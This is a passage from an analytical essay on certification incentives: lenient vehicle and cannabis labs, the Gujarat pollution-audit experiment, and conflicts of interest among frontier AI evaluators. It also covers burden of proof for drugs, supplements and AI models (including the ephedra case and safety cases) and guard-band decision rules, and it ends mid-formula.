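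Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Because only 7% of cars failed, even the smaller figure means that stations with one more competitor nearby passed about one more in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor seems to have had roughly three times the average effect.

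Nobody retested the cars, so the study infers leniency from the pattern of passes. The effect was absent at the 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. It was concentrated in cars from before 2001, which the rules made easier to pass by clearing their fault codes, and nearly vanished in newer ones. Recently opened garages, which most needed customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones. Any explanation other than leniency would have to account for all of these facts. The study still cannot show how much leniency would remain if the state assigned each car to a garage, because ordinary owners always chose for themselves. The state also enforced its rules, carrying out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010 and suspending or revoking 175 licences.

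Laboratories that test legal cannabis face a similar temptation, because products with more THC, the main intoxicant, sell for more. *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically* (Jikomes and Zoorob, 2018) found systematic differences in the levels that state-certified laboratories reported. The dataset contained duplicates, but removing them left about 215,000 entries and did not change the conclusions (Jikomes and Zoorob, *Author Correction*, 2020).

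The laboratories had not all tested the same plants, so the data cannot separate generous laboratories from ones that used different methods or attracted growers of stronger cannabis. A proficiency test would settle part of this. *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products* (Zoorob, 2021) looked for clearer evidence in about 142,000 results from Washington and 55,000 from Nevada. In both states the number of results jumped at 20% THC, a figure that shops and customers care about but that has no biological meaning. The laboratories may have nudged results upwards, or growers may have had batches retested until they got the number they wanted. The jump does not show which happened, but either practice would mislead buyers.

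### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen and paid, then measured the effects. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hire and pay, with pollution readings from three visits.

The audit system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified them every two years and could decertify anyone who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

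The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds such trials, 233 of them entered the new system. The researchers picked auditors for these plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked a sample of these plants.

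Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported fewer compliant readings at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of the particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

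The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up even when reports were truthful.

The experiment cannot show which of the changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the researchers had too few plants to test each one separately. Two findings hint at the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, but there was no randomised comparison for the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the rise. Audit firms also seem to have reported more accurately at plants still under the old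 system soon after those plants were back-checked.

### The remedies and their costs

If the state, or another body that the maker does not control, assigns the laboratory, the maker can no longer pick a lenient one or drop a strict one. The assigning body has to know which laboratories can do which tests, and makers will lobby it. Each new laboratory also needs time to learn the product, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this takes a lot of time, as it does for a financial auditor who has to understand a company's books. If neither side could end the assignment early, the laboratory would keep most of its independence.

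Under pooled funding, no developer pays for its own report. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each frontier developer pay into a common fund, for example 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. The developers would still supply most of the money, however, and if contributions were voluntary they could cut them after a run of unwelcome findings. Koivula and Tlaie also propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. The choice of assessor matters at least as much as the source of payment, because developers who could pick their own laboratory could still shop for a favorable one,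 even if the pool paid for it.

Flat fees stop laboratories from undercutting one another by skipping work, and a fee paid in advance cannot depend on the result. Laboratories can still compete by being lenient, as New York's garages did under fixed prices. A flat fee also pays a careless laboratory as much as a careful one. Bolton and colleagues warn that upfront payment may weaken a rating agency's reason to invest in accuracy, so they want someone to oversee the agency's methods. If the regulator sets the fee too low, it encourages laboratories to invent readings. A generous fee gives the laboratory more to lose if it is caught lying, as in Strausz's model, but it costs makers more and may keep small ones out of the market.

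Rotation forces the maker to change laboratories after a set number of years. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but false reports were still common. If the maker picks the successor, the outgoing laboratory still profits from a reputation for leniency among other makers. Each change also wastes what the old laboratory had learned. Koivula and Tlaie still want rotation for assessors who work with a single AI company, citing British rules for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation makes more sense when laboratories are assigned, because it limits how close the two sides can become and the maker doesn't choose the replacement.

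A rule that makes every engagement of a laboratory public directly addresses shopping. If the maker of the unsafe toaster had to disclose all three reports, the two fails would give the certifier reason to doubt the pass. Bolton and colleagues recommend combining such disclosure with upfront payment for credit ratings, because upfront payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but still lets the issuer choose among them. They concede that disclosure cannot cover informal inquiries made before anyone orders a rating. Laboratories would also have to register each test before starting it, or abandoned tests would go unrecorded. The main drawback is that makers may test less, because a failed prototype could bring bad publicity even though it reveals little about the finished product. A register open only to the certifier and regulator would reduce this problem, but buyers could not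 see the results.

Back-checks make false reporting risky even when few reports are checked. If a laboratory files ten false reports and a checker repeats a random fifth of all reports, the chance of rechecking at least one false report is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The checker must be competent and have no reason to protect the laboratory. In Gujarat, the colleges audited a different class of plant and so did not compete with the auditors for clients, though Duflo and colleagues accept that checkers and auditors might collude if the system ran for longer. They tentatively estimate that the whole package, including the plants' pollution controls, cost about $1,300 per plant and that cleaner air and water brought benefits of about $7,300. The estimate rests on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and omits some of the plants' costs.

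If a scheme could adopt only some of these remedies, it would do best to start with assignment and back-checks, because assignment removes the reward for leniency and back-checks add a penalty for it. This judgement rests on the incentives, since the Gujarat results don't show which remedies mattered most.

### AI evaluators' money and access

Frontier AI has few evaluation laboratories and even fewer clients for them. An evaluator that divides its work equally among four developers loses a quarter of it if one stops cooperating. This dependence is worrying because Bolton and colleagues find that credit rating agencies inflate ratings most for their biggest customers, and they cite research in which agencies did rate large issuers of complex securities more favourably.

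Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and she is a politician advocating a position, but it agrees with Saurous's public testimony. Neither statement shows that an evaluator has softened a particular finding.

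An evaluator can reduce its dependence on developers by refusing their money and living on grants. If it charges no fee, it loses no income when it reports bad news, and it can walk away from a developer that wants gentler wording without having to lay off staff. But it still needs access to the model, and without access it may have nothing to report to its funders. Saurous spoke of wanting developers to continue working with METR, and a grant does not remove that worry. Open models are an exception, because a grant-funded laboratory can download and test them without asking anyone. Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic funding as unpredictable and too small for the work, and some donors have stakes in AI companies.

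Shares in developers create a more personal conflict of interest. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked at the companies that build them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that they may still hold equity, which they usually cannot sell for some time. An evaluator whose savings depend on a developer's share price has a reason to judge that developer leniently, and possibly to judge its competitors harshly. Disclosing the shares is easy but leaves the incentive in place. Barring shareholders from an assessment removes the incentive, but may exclude the people who left the developer most recently and know its current systems best. A laboratory with enough staff could assign them to developers in which they hold no shares. This is harder for very small evaluators, which is one more reason they struggle to be independent.

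Support is growing for separating payment for an evaluation from the choice of evaluator. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 crash and wants companies and governments to pool funding for evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. An expert panel advising California's governor has recommended that the state consider assigning evaluators itself.

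Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluation than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms shared the work in the first year and all measured the same list of pollutants. Only a few organisations, and sometimes only one, may be able to test a model for something like scheming. Paying evaluators from a pool would not guarantee them access to models either. A plant in Gujarat that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. An AI developer that can legally turn evaluators away keeps its main means of putting pressure on them, whoever pays them. A scheme that relies on pooled money should therefore also guarantee that an evaluator who reports unfavourable results gets access to the next model.

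A second laboratory could back-check an AI evaluation by repeating a random fifth of the tasks, if the developer kept the tested version of the model available. It could instead regrade the first laboratory's stored transcripts, which would be cheaper and would not require access to the model. Either check would catch invented or selectively reported results.

AI evaluators, however, seem less likely to invent numbers than to describe a worrying result mildly or stop looking a little early. Their work may be closer to forensic risk scoring, which leaves room for judgement, than to measuring smoke from a boiler. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to leave evaluators full editorial control and to give several groups the same access as the developer's own safety staff. A second group with that access could notice that the first had left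 out a test, which repeating the first group's tests would not reveal.

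## Deciding who must prove safety before approval

Even a careful laboratory with full access will leave some questions about a product unanswered, and a regulator must then decide whether the product may be sold anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works under opposite rules for drugs and dietary supplements. A drug maker must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, whereas the government must show that a supplement is unsafe.

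### Drugs and dietary supplements

The U.S. Code bans the sale of a new drug across state lines until the FDA has approved a new drug application (NDA), which must include full reports of studies of the drug's safety and effectiveness. The FDA can reject a drug without any evidence that it harms people. *Refusal to approve an NDA*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows rejection if the results do not show the drug to be safe, if the company did not run adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods, or if there is too little information to tell. The FDA may also refuse a drug if well-controlled studies do not show that it works. It applies these grounds differently to drugs for life-threatening illnesses, where patients have more to lose from a refusal.

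Congress chose the opposite rule for supplements in the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994. Under the U.S. Code, a supplement is illegal if it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label directs, but the government bears the burden of proof on every element. Makers do not have to run clinical trials or any other tests before selling a supplement.

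The act is stricter about new ingredients. The government still has the burden of proof, but it only has to show that there is too little information to give reasonable assurance of safety, not that the ingredient is dangerous.

### The ephedra case

The supplements rule faced its hardest test with ephedra, a plant containing stimulants with effects similar to adrenaline's. Companies sold it for weight loss and athletic performance, and during the 1990s the FDA received reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths among users. According to the FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004), the agency proposed in June 1997 to ban supplements with 8 milligrams or more of the stimulants per serving and to require labels with instructions to stop use after seven days.

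In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, agreed that there was cause for concern but criticised the FDA for basing its dose limits on reports of adverse events. Such reports do not show how many people took ephedra without trouble, or how many of those who fell ill would have done so anyway. In 2001 the health department's inspector general also found that reporting systems typically pick up only a small proportion of adverse events. By then the FDA had withdrawn the dose limits and the seven-day warning.

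Better data was scarce partly because of where the burden of proof lay. The Department of Justice's *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*, a 2007 brief defending the FDA's eventual ban, explains that manufacturers did not have to run trials, so there were few good ones. By the time the FDA needed trials, it had so many reports of serious harm that it thought sponsoring or encouraging them would be unethical. It commissioned an analysis from the scientist Mario Inchiosa, who used studies of adrenaline, adjusted for adrenaline's greater potency, and concluded that even 9 milligrams of the stimulants a day might be dangerous.

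In February 2004 the FDA banned ephedra supplements at every dose, almost seven years after its first proposal. This was its first ban on a supplement, and by then it had collected about 19,000 reports of adverse events and more than 48,000 public comments.

Nutraceutical, a manufacturer, sued over low doses of 10 milligrams a day or less. A district court ruled for the company, holding that weighing risks against benefits would in effect force manufacturers to prove a benefit, and that the FDA could not meet its burden of proof by saying it could not find a safe dose. An appeals court reversed this in August 2006. It held that the burden had stayed with the FDA, because the agency had gathered the evidence on both benefits and risks, and that this evidence showed that any dose more likely than not posed an unreasonable risk. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2007 (*Nutraceutical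 Corp. v. Von Eschenbach*).

A government can meet this burden, but with ephedra it took the FDA almost ten years from the first proposal to the end of the litigation. The rule did not cause all of the delay. For example, the FDA had to reopen its consultation in 1997 because it had left documents out of the record. One case also can't show whether the rule does more good than harm, since a drug-style rule would have kept many harmless supplements off the market too. The rule's most worrying effect was to discourage research, because a maker who paid for a trial of ephedra risked giving the FDA the evidence it lacked.

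### Who can produce the evidence more cheaply

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, asked which allocation of the burden makes a lawsuit cheapest. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and either can present it at some cost. The side with the burden presents the evidence only when it is favourable. The other side never presents anything, because it wins by default if its opponent stays silent. The expected cost of giving a side the burden is the chance that the evidence favours that side, multiplied by that side's cost of presenting it. The court should give the burden to the side with the lower expected cost.

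Applied to approvals, the model gives less support than one might expect for making developers prove safety. Suppose 90% of models are safe and a developer can prove a safe model is safe for $1 million. If developers have the burden, the expected cost is $900,000 per model. If the government has the burden, it presents evidence only for the unsafe 10%, which is cheaper unless proving a model dangerous costs more than $9 million. Proving danger probably costs much less than that for an ordinary household product, but the government might well need to spend more on a frontier model, because the developer holds the internal tests and knows which of them matter. Hay and Spier point out that a right to demand the other side's files does not remove this advantage, since an outsider may have to search through many useless ones.

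Their model assumes that decisive evidence already exists. In the ephedra case it did not, and the burden of proof mattered mainly because it affected whether anyone would produce that evidence. The model also leaves out the consequences of wrong decisions, which cannot occur in it because the evidence is always decisive.

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) asks how strong the evidence should be before a court holds someone liable, and judges the answer by its effect on behaviour. A low requirement deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, because people fear that a court will blame them by mistake. He finds surprisingly little reasoning behind the usual standards, such as "more likely than not", and compares them with medicine. A sensible doctor weighs how much an operation would help a sick patient against how much it would hurt a healthy one, rather than operating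 whenever the chance of disease passes 50%.

Kaplow also argues that high stakes alone do not justify a stricter standard, because the standard should depend on the ratio of harm to benefit, and multiplying both by the same factor leaves that ratio unchanged. By this reasoning, the common argument that a developer should bear the burden of proof because its model could cause a catastrophe fails if the model could also do good on the same scale.

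### The approval threshold

The same weighing gives a rule for approvals. Let p be the chance that a product is unsafe, B the benefit of approving it if it is safe, and H the harm of approving it if it is not. Refusing it brings neither. Approval is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

(1 − p)B > pH, which means p < B/(B + H)

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the regulator should approve anything with less than a 50% chance of being unsafe. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 1%. The FDA reasoned similarly about ephedra. It found only a modest, short-term weight loss benefit, and held that without a sufficient benefit, even a relatively small risk of serious harm may be unreasonable.

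When a laboratory passes a model, the chance that the model is unsafe must be below this threshold. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are unsafe, and the laboratory wrongly fails 10% of the 900 safe ones, so 810 safe models pass. How far a buyer can trust a pass then depends on how many of the 100 unsafe models the laboratory detects.

| Unsafe models caught | Unsafe models passed | Safe models passed | Share of passed models that are unsafe |
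|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 810 | 8% |
| 80% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| 92% | 8 | 810 | just under 1% |

Before testing, a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. A pass from a laboratory that catches 30% of unsafe models barely lowers that risk. A pass from one that catches 80% lowers it greatly, but still not enough to meet a 1% threshold. The regulator would need a better laboratory or further evidence from the developer.

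The formula also helps to decide who should bear the burden of proof. With a 10% chance of danger and a 1% threshold, the regulator should refuse a model it knows nothing more about, so the developer has to provide evidence that the model is safe. If the harm were only four times the benefit, the threshold would be 20%, and the regulator should approve the same model unless somebody produced evidence against it. A failed test would be enough, because 47% of the models that fail at the laboratory that catches 80% of unsafe models are unsafe, as are 25% of those that fail at the weaker laboratory.

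A refusal is seldom final, which lowers the threshold. If three more months of testing would settle the question, a refusal loses only three months of the model's benefit, or an eighth of B for a model that would be useful for two years. With H still at 99 times B, the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.13%. This argument for waiting weakens if the extra testing takes longer or is less likely to reveal anything.

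Nobody has measured any of these inputs for frontier models, so a regulator could justify almost any conclusion by choosing the right value of H. The formula is still useful for locating disagreements. Two people who both want to prevent catastrophes may differ only on whether one model in ten or one in ten thousand is dangerous.

### How applicants respond to the rule

The formula treats the share of unsafe products as fixed, although the approval rule can change it. Kaplow's (2012) formal analysis, *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, finds that the best standard differs markedly from one based only on how likely guilt is given the evidence. He considers the medical comparison fairly close for rules that regulate future conduct, as approvals do, but much less close for rules that also influence what people do beforehand. Approvals have some of this influence too, because companies consider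 the rule when deciding what to build and submit.

In 2016 the economist Aleksey Tetenov modelled companies that know more about their products than the regulator does. A company with a bad drug may pay for a trial in the hope of passing by luck. If the trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million, the gamble is profitable on average only if the chance of a lucky pass is above 10%. A regulator can therefore deter such companies by keeping that chance no higher than the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. Tetenov put this ratio at about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial.

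The cost of testing would deter an AI developer much less. If an evaluation costs $1 million and the release is worth $1 billion, the cost deters a developer from submitting an unsafe model only if the laboratory passes fewer than 0.1% of such models, and no laboratory is likely to pass so few. Failing must therefore bring some other loss, such as bad publicity or a long wait before the developer may apply again. If the laboratory passes 20% of unsafe models, that loss must be at least about a quarter of the release's value to deter the developer. Unlimited retests would remove this deterrent, for the same reason that shopping among laboratories does.

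In a 2019 paper on research and approval, Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani model an applicant who watches results arrive and decides when to stop testing. The applicant stops when the evidence is good enough for approval, or when it is so poor that more research is unlikely to be worth the expense. A regulator should therefore expect applications that only just meet the standard. Raising the standard makes applicants with promising results test for longer, but it also makes those with mixed early results give up sooner, including some whose products would have turned out to be safe.

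Sanchirico (2008) finds in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, placing the burden of proof on the other party gives the first party the strongest incentive to behave well. He is writing about litigation over past conduct, so although his finding seems to favour developers, it is a better argument for requiring an injured person to prove a developer's carelessness than for allowing an untested model to go on sale.

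### Safety cases for frontier models

The argument for putting the burden of proof on frontier developers rests mostly on their knowledge and resources. They have the model before anyone else, hold the records of its training, and can pay for tests that a public agency cannot afford. If the government had the burden instead, it would have to find dangers before release in a system it may barely have seen. In a framework that NTIA quotes, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC add that the alternative leaves the job to under-resourced agencies or to people already harmed. Putting the burden on developers would also reverse the incentive that the ephedra makers had, because a developer without evidence of safety could not sell its model.

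A developer could meet this burden with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe a process in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and whoever decides on the release starts by assuming the system is unsafe. In the case, the developer has to state an objective, argue that the system meets it, support each step of the argument with evidence, and specify the conditions under which the argument holds.

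In an illustrative safety case, the developer aims to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer argues that the model is too weak to cause such an event. The evidence includes capability tests, consultations with experts about which capabilities would be dangerous, and a report from outside specialists who tried to misuse the model. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, and must write a new case if they improve by more than that. No feasible number of test runs could directly establish a figure like one in ten million, so the case would have to depend mostly on the argument that the model is too weak.

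Regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways already require safety cases before they license a facility. The approach spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules gave companies too little reason to look for dangers the rules had missed. Most practitioners think safety cases work, according to Buhl and colleagues, but there is little empirical evidence of this, and some critics say they create false confidence.

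Safety cases are attractive for frontier AI mainly because they let the developer choose the methods, whereas fixed rules would soon be out of date. But they are harder to review, because the reviewer has to judge a long, technical and partly confidential argument instead of checking whether the developer followed a rule. If the reviewer cannot find the flaws in that argument, the developer bears the burden of proof only formally.

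### Objections to the developer's burden

A developer required to prove a model safe would have to bring the chance of serious harm below some threshold. Many people object that this requirement would amount to a ban, because nobody can prove a frontier model safe. They are right if proof means certainty, but drug makers do not have to provide certainty either. The objection is harder to answer for the most capable models. The argument that a model is too weak to do much damage stops working as models improve, and Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous ones.

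Requiring developers to prove safety could therefore keep some models off the market for years. Whether this counts against the rule depends on how the harm from a dangerous model compares with the benefit of a safe one. If one in ten of these models would be dangerous and the harm would be 99 times the benefit, it is right to ban them until better evidence arrives. If the harm would be only four times the benefit, the ban would waste a great deal of benefit. Legislators who adopt the rule should admit that some models may not qualify for a long time.

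Smaller companies fear that having to prove safety before approval would protect large ones. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, told NTIA that compulsory licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. The International Center for Law & Economics warned that licensing could delay even corrections to products already in use. In the same consultation, OpenAI supported licensing the most capable future models, which probably did not reassure smaller companies.

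Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) argues that compulsory tests should cover only the largest and most computationally intensive systems. This seems mostly right, since a company that can afford to train such a model can usually afford to have it tested. Anthropic has an interest in the question, but it acknowledges that an accurate safety test that is hard to carry out would favour richer companies. To keep costs down, it proposes a fast automated test that errs on the side of flagging problems, followed by a thorough expert examination if it flags one.

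Using an automated test to decide which models experts examine saves money but lets more unsafe models through, because both stages have to catch an unsafe model. If the test catches 95% of unsafe models and the experts catch 80% of those, the two stages together catch 76%, fewer than the experts would have caught by examining every model. A regulator could let developers install an urgent safety fix immediately and submit the evidence afterwards.

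The objection that most troubles people who worry about AI risk is that careful developers would wait for approval while careless ones went ahead. Refusing to approve a model does little good if customers switch to a more dangerous one. This objection is strong against a voluntary scheme, because only careful developers would join. The drug law avoids the problem by placing the burden of proof on any company that wants to sell to Americans, including foreign ones. Careful developers should also find the burden lighter, since they will already have done much of the work.

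A rule about sales would still not cover models that companies abroad sell to each other, or models that a developer uses only internally. To cover internal use, the burden of proof would have to apply before the developer started using the model. For models abroad, Anthropic hopes that countries will recognise one another's tests, but this assumes the other countries want to test at all.

### When a developer withholds evidence

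A developer with the burden of proof may submit its good results and withhold the bad ones. Hay and Spier explain why a judge who knows that a defendant has a reliable video of an accident, but has not shown it, may infer that the video probably favours the other side. This inference holds whether the standard of proof is high or low.

A regulator can infer more from a withheld test result when developers have fewer other reasons to withhold it. Suppose 1,000 developers each have an internal test of a model, and 100 of the models are unsafe. All 100 developers of unsafe models withhold their results, and so do 180 of the other 900, to protect trade secrets. A model whose results are withheld then has a 36% chance of being unsafe (100 out of 280), compared with 10% for all models. If the regulator offers a secure room in which its staff can read the results without copying them, perhaps only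 18 developers of safe models will still refuse. A model whose developer refuses would then have an 85% chance of being unsafe (100 out of 118).

The regulator should therefore first offer the developer a confidential way to show the evidence, and treat it as a serious warning if the developer still doesn't show it. Some material, such as details of how to make a pathogen, may be too hazardous to show most reviewers. In those cases, a government body with the right clearances could read it and report whether it supports the developer's claim.

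The drug rules avoid most of this guesswork. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA may refuse an application if the company leaves out a study it sponsored, or other relevant information from any source, without explaining why. It may also refuse if the company does not give inspectors an adequate opportunity to see its facilities and records. The FDA does not have to work out what the missing study would have shown. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to list every relevant internal test and outside evaluation, including those it stopped early.

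A rule against withholding test results could give developers a reason to avoid tests that might reveal problems, since they cannot be blamed for withholding results that do not exist. The drug rules address this by making inadequate testing a separate ground for refusing approval. An AI regulator would have to do the same and name the minimum tests, even if it otherwise left the methods to the developer.

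### Splitting the burden by claim

The burden of proof can be divided between parties, because a safety case consists of separate claims that different parties may be better placed to prove. The developer can show from its own records whether the laboratory tested the version that customers will get and whether the safeguards were switched on, so the developer should have to prove both.

For rarer or more speculative dangers, one party can bear the burden of production and the other the burden of persuasion. A developer could never finish disproving every harm that anyone could imagine, so a critic could first have to produce concrete evidence, such as a method of misuse that others can repeat. The developer would then have to persuade the regulator that the danger is small enough. The 1994 rule for new supplement ingredients suggests another compromise, in which the regulator has to show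 an important gap in the developer's evidence, but not that the model is dangerous.

The rules should also say who must prove a model's benefits, since the threshold depends on them. In the ephedra case the FDA gathered the evidence on benefits itself, which was manageable for a weight-loss product but would be an enormous job for a general-purpose model. A developer who wants a looser threshold because its model is unusually valuable should have to prove that value, as drug makers do. For minor faults, such as mediocre tax advice, the government could keep the burden of proof, as it does for most consumer goods.

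Splitting the burden of proof makes it easier to set each standard too low. If a model is safe only when five independent claims are all true, and each is 99% certain, the chance that all five are true is about 95% (0.99⁵). That leaves a risk of about 5%. If the acceptable risk is 1%, each claim would have to be about 99.8% certain.

When safety claims back each other up, a disaster requires all of them to be wrong, which can be much less likely than one being wrong. For example, suppose a disaster requires a model that can help with an attack and safeguards that fail to stop it. If the developer's evidence leaves a 10% chance of each, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 1%. A reviewer should check closely whether they are independent, because a developer that has underestimated attackers' skill may be wrong about both the model's abilities and its safeguards.

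## Setting the rule for pass, fail and undecided

After lawmakers have decided who must prove a claim, somebody has to turn that decision into a rule that a laboratory can apply to a numerical result. This decision rule sets which results pass, which fail, and whether any count as undecided.

### Guard bands

Suppose the law caps some property of a product at 100 units and a laboratory measures 94, with an expanded uncertainty (the 95% margin) of 10. Expanded uncertainty is normally twice the standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the possible errors. The standard uncertainty here is therefore 5, and the reading is 1.2 standard uncertainties below the cap. If the errors follow a bell curve and the laboratory knows nothing else about the product, the true value has an 11.5% chance of exceeding 100.

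OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from a joint committee of eight international organisations, describes the main ways to decide such a case. Under simple acceptance, the laboratory passes any product that reads at or below the cap of 100. The maker and the buyer share the risk of error, since a product that reads exactly 100 is as likely to be over the cap as under it.

Under guarded acceptance, the laboratory passes a product only if the reading is below the cap by at least a set margin, called a guard band. With a guard band of U, the product needs a reading of 90 or less to pass.

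Guarded rejection puts the margin on the other side of the limit, so the laboratory fails a product only if the reading is above 110. Police use this rule for speeding. In OIML's example, the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket, so with a limit of 100 km/h they ticket only drivers measured at 107 or above. A driver measured at 105 is about 99% likely to have been speeding but gets no ticket.

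*Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) lists common guard bands and their risks. It was published by ILAC, an association of laboratory accreditors since replaced by Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. For the cap of 100, the guard bands and risks are as follows (the last figure is calculated from the same bell curve).

| Guard band | Highest reading that passes | Chance that a product with that reading exceeds the cap |
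|---|---|---|
| 3U below the cap | 70 | under one in a million |
| 1.5U below the cap | 85 | under 0.16% |
| U below the cap | 90 | under 2.5% |
| 0.83U below the cap | 91.7 | 5% |
| None | 100 | 50% |
| U above the cap | 110 | about 98% |

With a guard band of U, the reading of 94 fails if the maker must prove compliance, although the product is 88.5% likely to comply. If the regulator must prove a breach, both 94 and 106 pass, although a product with a reading of 106 is 88.5% likely to exceed the cap. Between 90 and 110 neither side can prove its case, so the result depends only on who bears the burden of proof.

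### Whose uncertainty counts

ISO 14253-1, the standard for checking machined parts, counts measurement uncertainty against whichever party has the burden of proof. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023). A supplier who wants to show that a part complies has to measure it at least a guard band inside the limit, and a customer who wants to reject the part has to measure it at least a guard band outside. If a third-party laboratory takes the measurement, its uncertainty still counts against the party that needs the result, even if the laboratory is neutral.

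The default guard band has shrunk. OIML's guide describes an older edition of the standard that used a guard band of U, which gives the limits of 90 and 110. The 2017 edition, which ISO (2017) lists as current after a review in 2023, requires a 95% probability that a product complies before it can pass, or that it does not comply before it can fail. For a single cap, this makes the guard band 1.65u, or 8.25 units, so the limits become 91.75 and 108.25. A reading of 94 is still undecided, but a reading of 91 is undecided under the old default and passes under the new one. The standard's drafters thought the old guard band made production needlessly expensive. The parties can agree in writing on a different probability.

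This principle gives the party with the burden a reason to pay for better measurements. If the maker finds a laboratory with an uncertainty of 5 instead of 10, the highest passing reading under a guard band of U rises from 90 to 95, and its product passes with a reading of 94. The other party benefits from less precise measurements. If a government had to prove that an AI model was dangerous, the developer would benefit from anything that made the evaluation less precise, such as a short testing period or a cap on the number of queries.

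It also gives the party with the burden of proof a reason to understate its uncertainty. A laboratory that claimed an uncertainty of 5 without achieving it would get the same pass as one that achieved it. Proficiency tests scored with En numbers can catch this. The World Anti-Doping Agency removes the incentive by using the same guard band for all laboratories, whatever uncertainty each one claims. According to ILAC, the agency usually bases the guard band on how laboratories performed in proficiency tests. An AI regulator could do the same once several evaluators had tested the same model.

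Simple acceptance gives neither side a reason to measure well, so schemes that use it generally cap the uncertainty of the test. In one of OIML's examples, an instrument passes only if that uncertainty is at most a third of the permitted error.

A reseller has to prove to its customers that a product complies, and to reject the product it has to prove to its supplier that it doesn't. With a measurement of 94, it can do neither. ISO 14253-1 suggests that the reseller rely on the supplier's own test results. A company that builds a medical chatbot on a developer's model would be in a similar position, and would benefit from getting the developer's test results before signing the contract.

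All these probabilities leave out what was known about the product before the measurement. Suppose earlier inspections show that this maker's products average 80 units with a standard deviation of 10. Combining that record with the reading of 94 lowers the chance that this product exceeds the cap from 11.5% to about 2.5%. ISO 14253-1 excludes such knowledge by design. A regulator could allow its use for a maker with a long and independently checked record, but no frontier developer has one yet.

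### Counting failures instead of measuring a quantity

Many AI evaluations count failures, such as times when a model helps with a request it should refuse. Statisticians would express the burden of proof through the null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data refute it. The null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is above the allowed limit if the developer has the burden, and that it is within the limit if the regulator does.

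Say the limit is a failure rate of 1%. A developer with the burden needs a result that a model at the limit would produce no more than 5% of the time. If the developer hopes for a run of n trials without a failure, the condition is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

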